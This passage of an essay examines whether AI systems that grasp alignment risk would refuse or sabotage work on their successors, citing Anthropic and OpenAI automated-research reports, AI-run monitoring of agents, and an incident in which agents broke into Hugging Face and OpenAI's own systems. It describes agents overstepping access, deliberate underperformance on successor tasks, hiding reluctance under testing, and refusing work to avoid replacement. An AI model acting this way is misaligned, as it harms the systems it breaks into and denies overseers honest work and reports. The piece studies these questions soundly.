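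Salib anticipated something like this when he wrote that people could waste the chance to solve alignment by pushing AI past human level themselves. A footnote includes the case where people run millions of human-level AIs and let them coordinate freely, which together would amount to a superintelligence. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. That is far fewer, and Anthropic screens what they do, but it is a step towards the case in the footnote.

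The forecast is therefore hard to test while people make the decisions, but his explanation for it is easier to test. If AIs that understand the danger want to avoid creating stronger ones, some of them should be reluctant to help, even when they can't prevent the work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of automated research don't describe any model that refused or spoiled work because it would lead to a successor. But both companies were measuring how much research AI does, which is a poor way to find such cases, and a model that deliberately ran a bad experiment could look just like one that made a mistake.

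One could test for reluctance by giving a model pairs of equally hard research tasks, and truthfully telling it that one will help to train its successor and the other will improve, say, weather forecasts. If it succeeded at 75 per cent of the weather tasks and 60 per cent of the successor tasks, the difference would need explaining. If it did equally well at both, the model might not object to being replaced, might not apply the general argument about successors to itself, or might have learned in training to do whatever work it is given. Any of these would count against Salib's expectation that an AI able to see the danger will act on it. A model that knew it was being tested could also hide its reluctance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) argue that the most widely used tests so far don't show whether people's ability to oversee AI research is keeping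 pace with it, and propose measures that would.

The attack on Hugging Face slowed work on OpenAI's next models, though the agents had not planned this. When OpenAI discovered that its agents had also broken into its own research systems, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

### When the makers do the improving

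An AI that refuses to help build its successor takes away only its own contribution. Suppose people working alone would need 12 months to build the next model, and the current model's help cuts this to four. If the model refuses, the successor arrives eight months later. The delay could be shorter, since the company might retrain the model or use an older one that doesn't object. Refusal would prevent the successor only if people could no longer build it themselves and every suitable AI refused.

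OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can easily work round the loss of one model. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI imposed this restriction, but researchers would have had much the same reason to switch if Astra itself had refused to work.

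In the paperclip story, the agent never stops improving itself because of its goal, but companies have their own reasons to keep improving AI. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but worries that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Shortly after OpenAI published its figures on faster research, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

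People can therefore build the powerful agent that Salib's cautious AI would have declined to build. If training gives that agent a bad goal, it can be dangerous even though no earlier AI would have chosen to build it. The earlier AIs may even make a bad goal more likely. Anthropic warns that the rare misaligned behaviour of present models could become more frequent, and harder to understand, as models build their successors.

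Leaving the decision with people lets them stop, as OpenAI did for two weeks. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and AI now does most of the monitoring. Anthropic runs an automatic check on every action its agents take on its main internal platform, and in August this blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious cases to a person.
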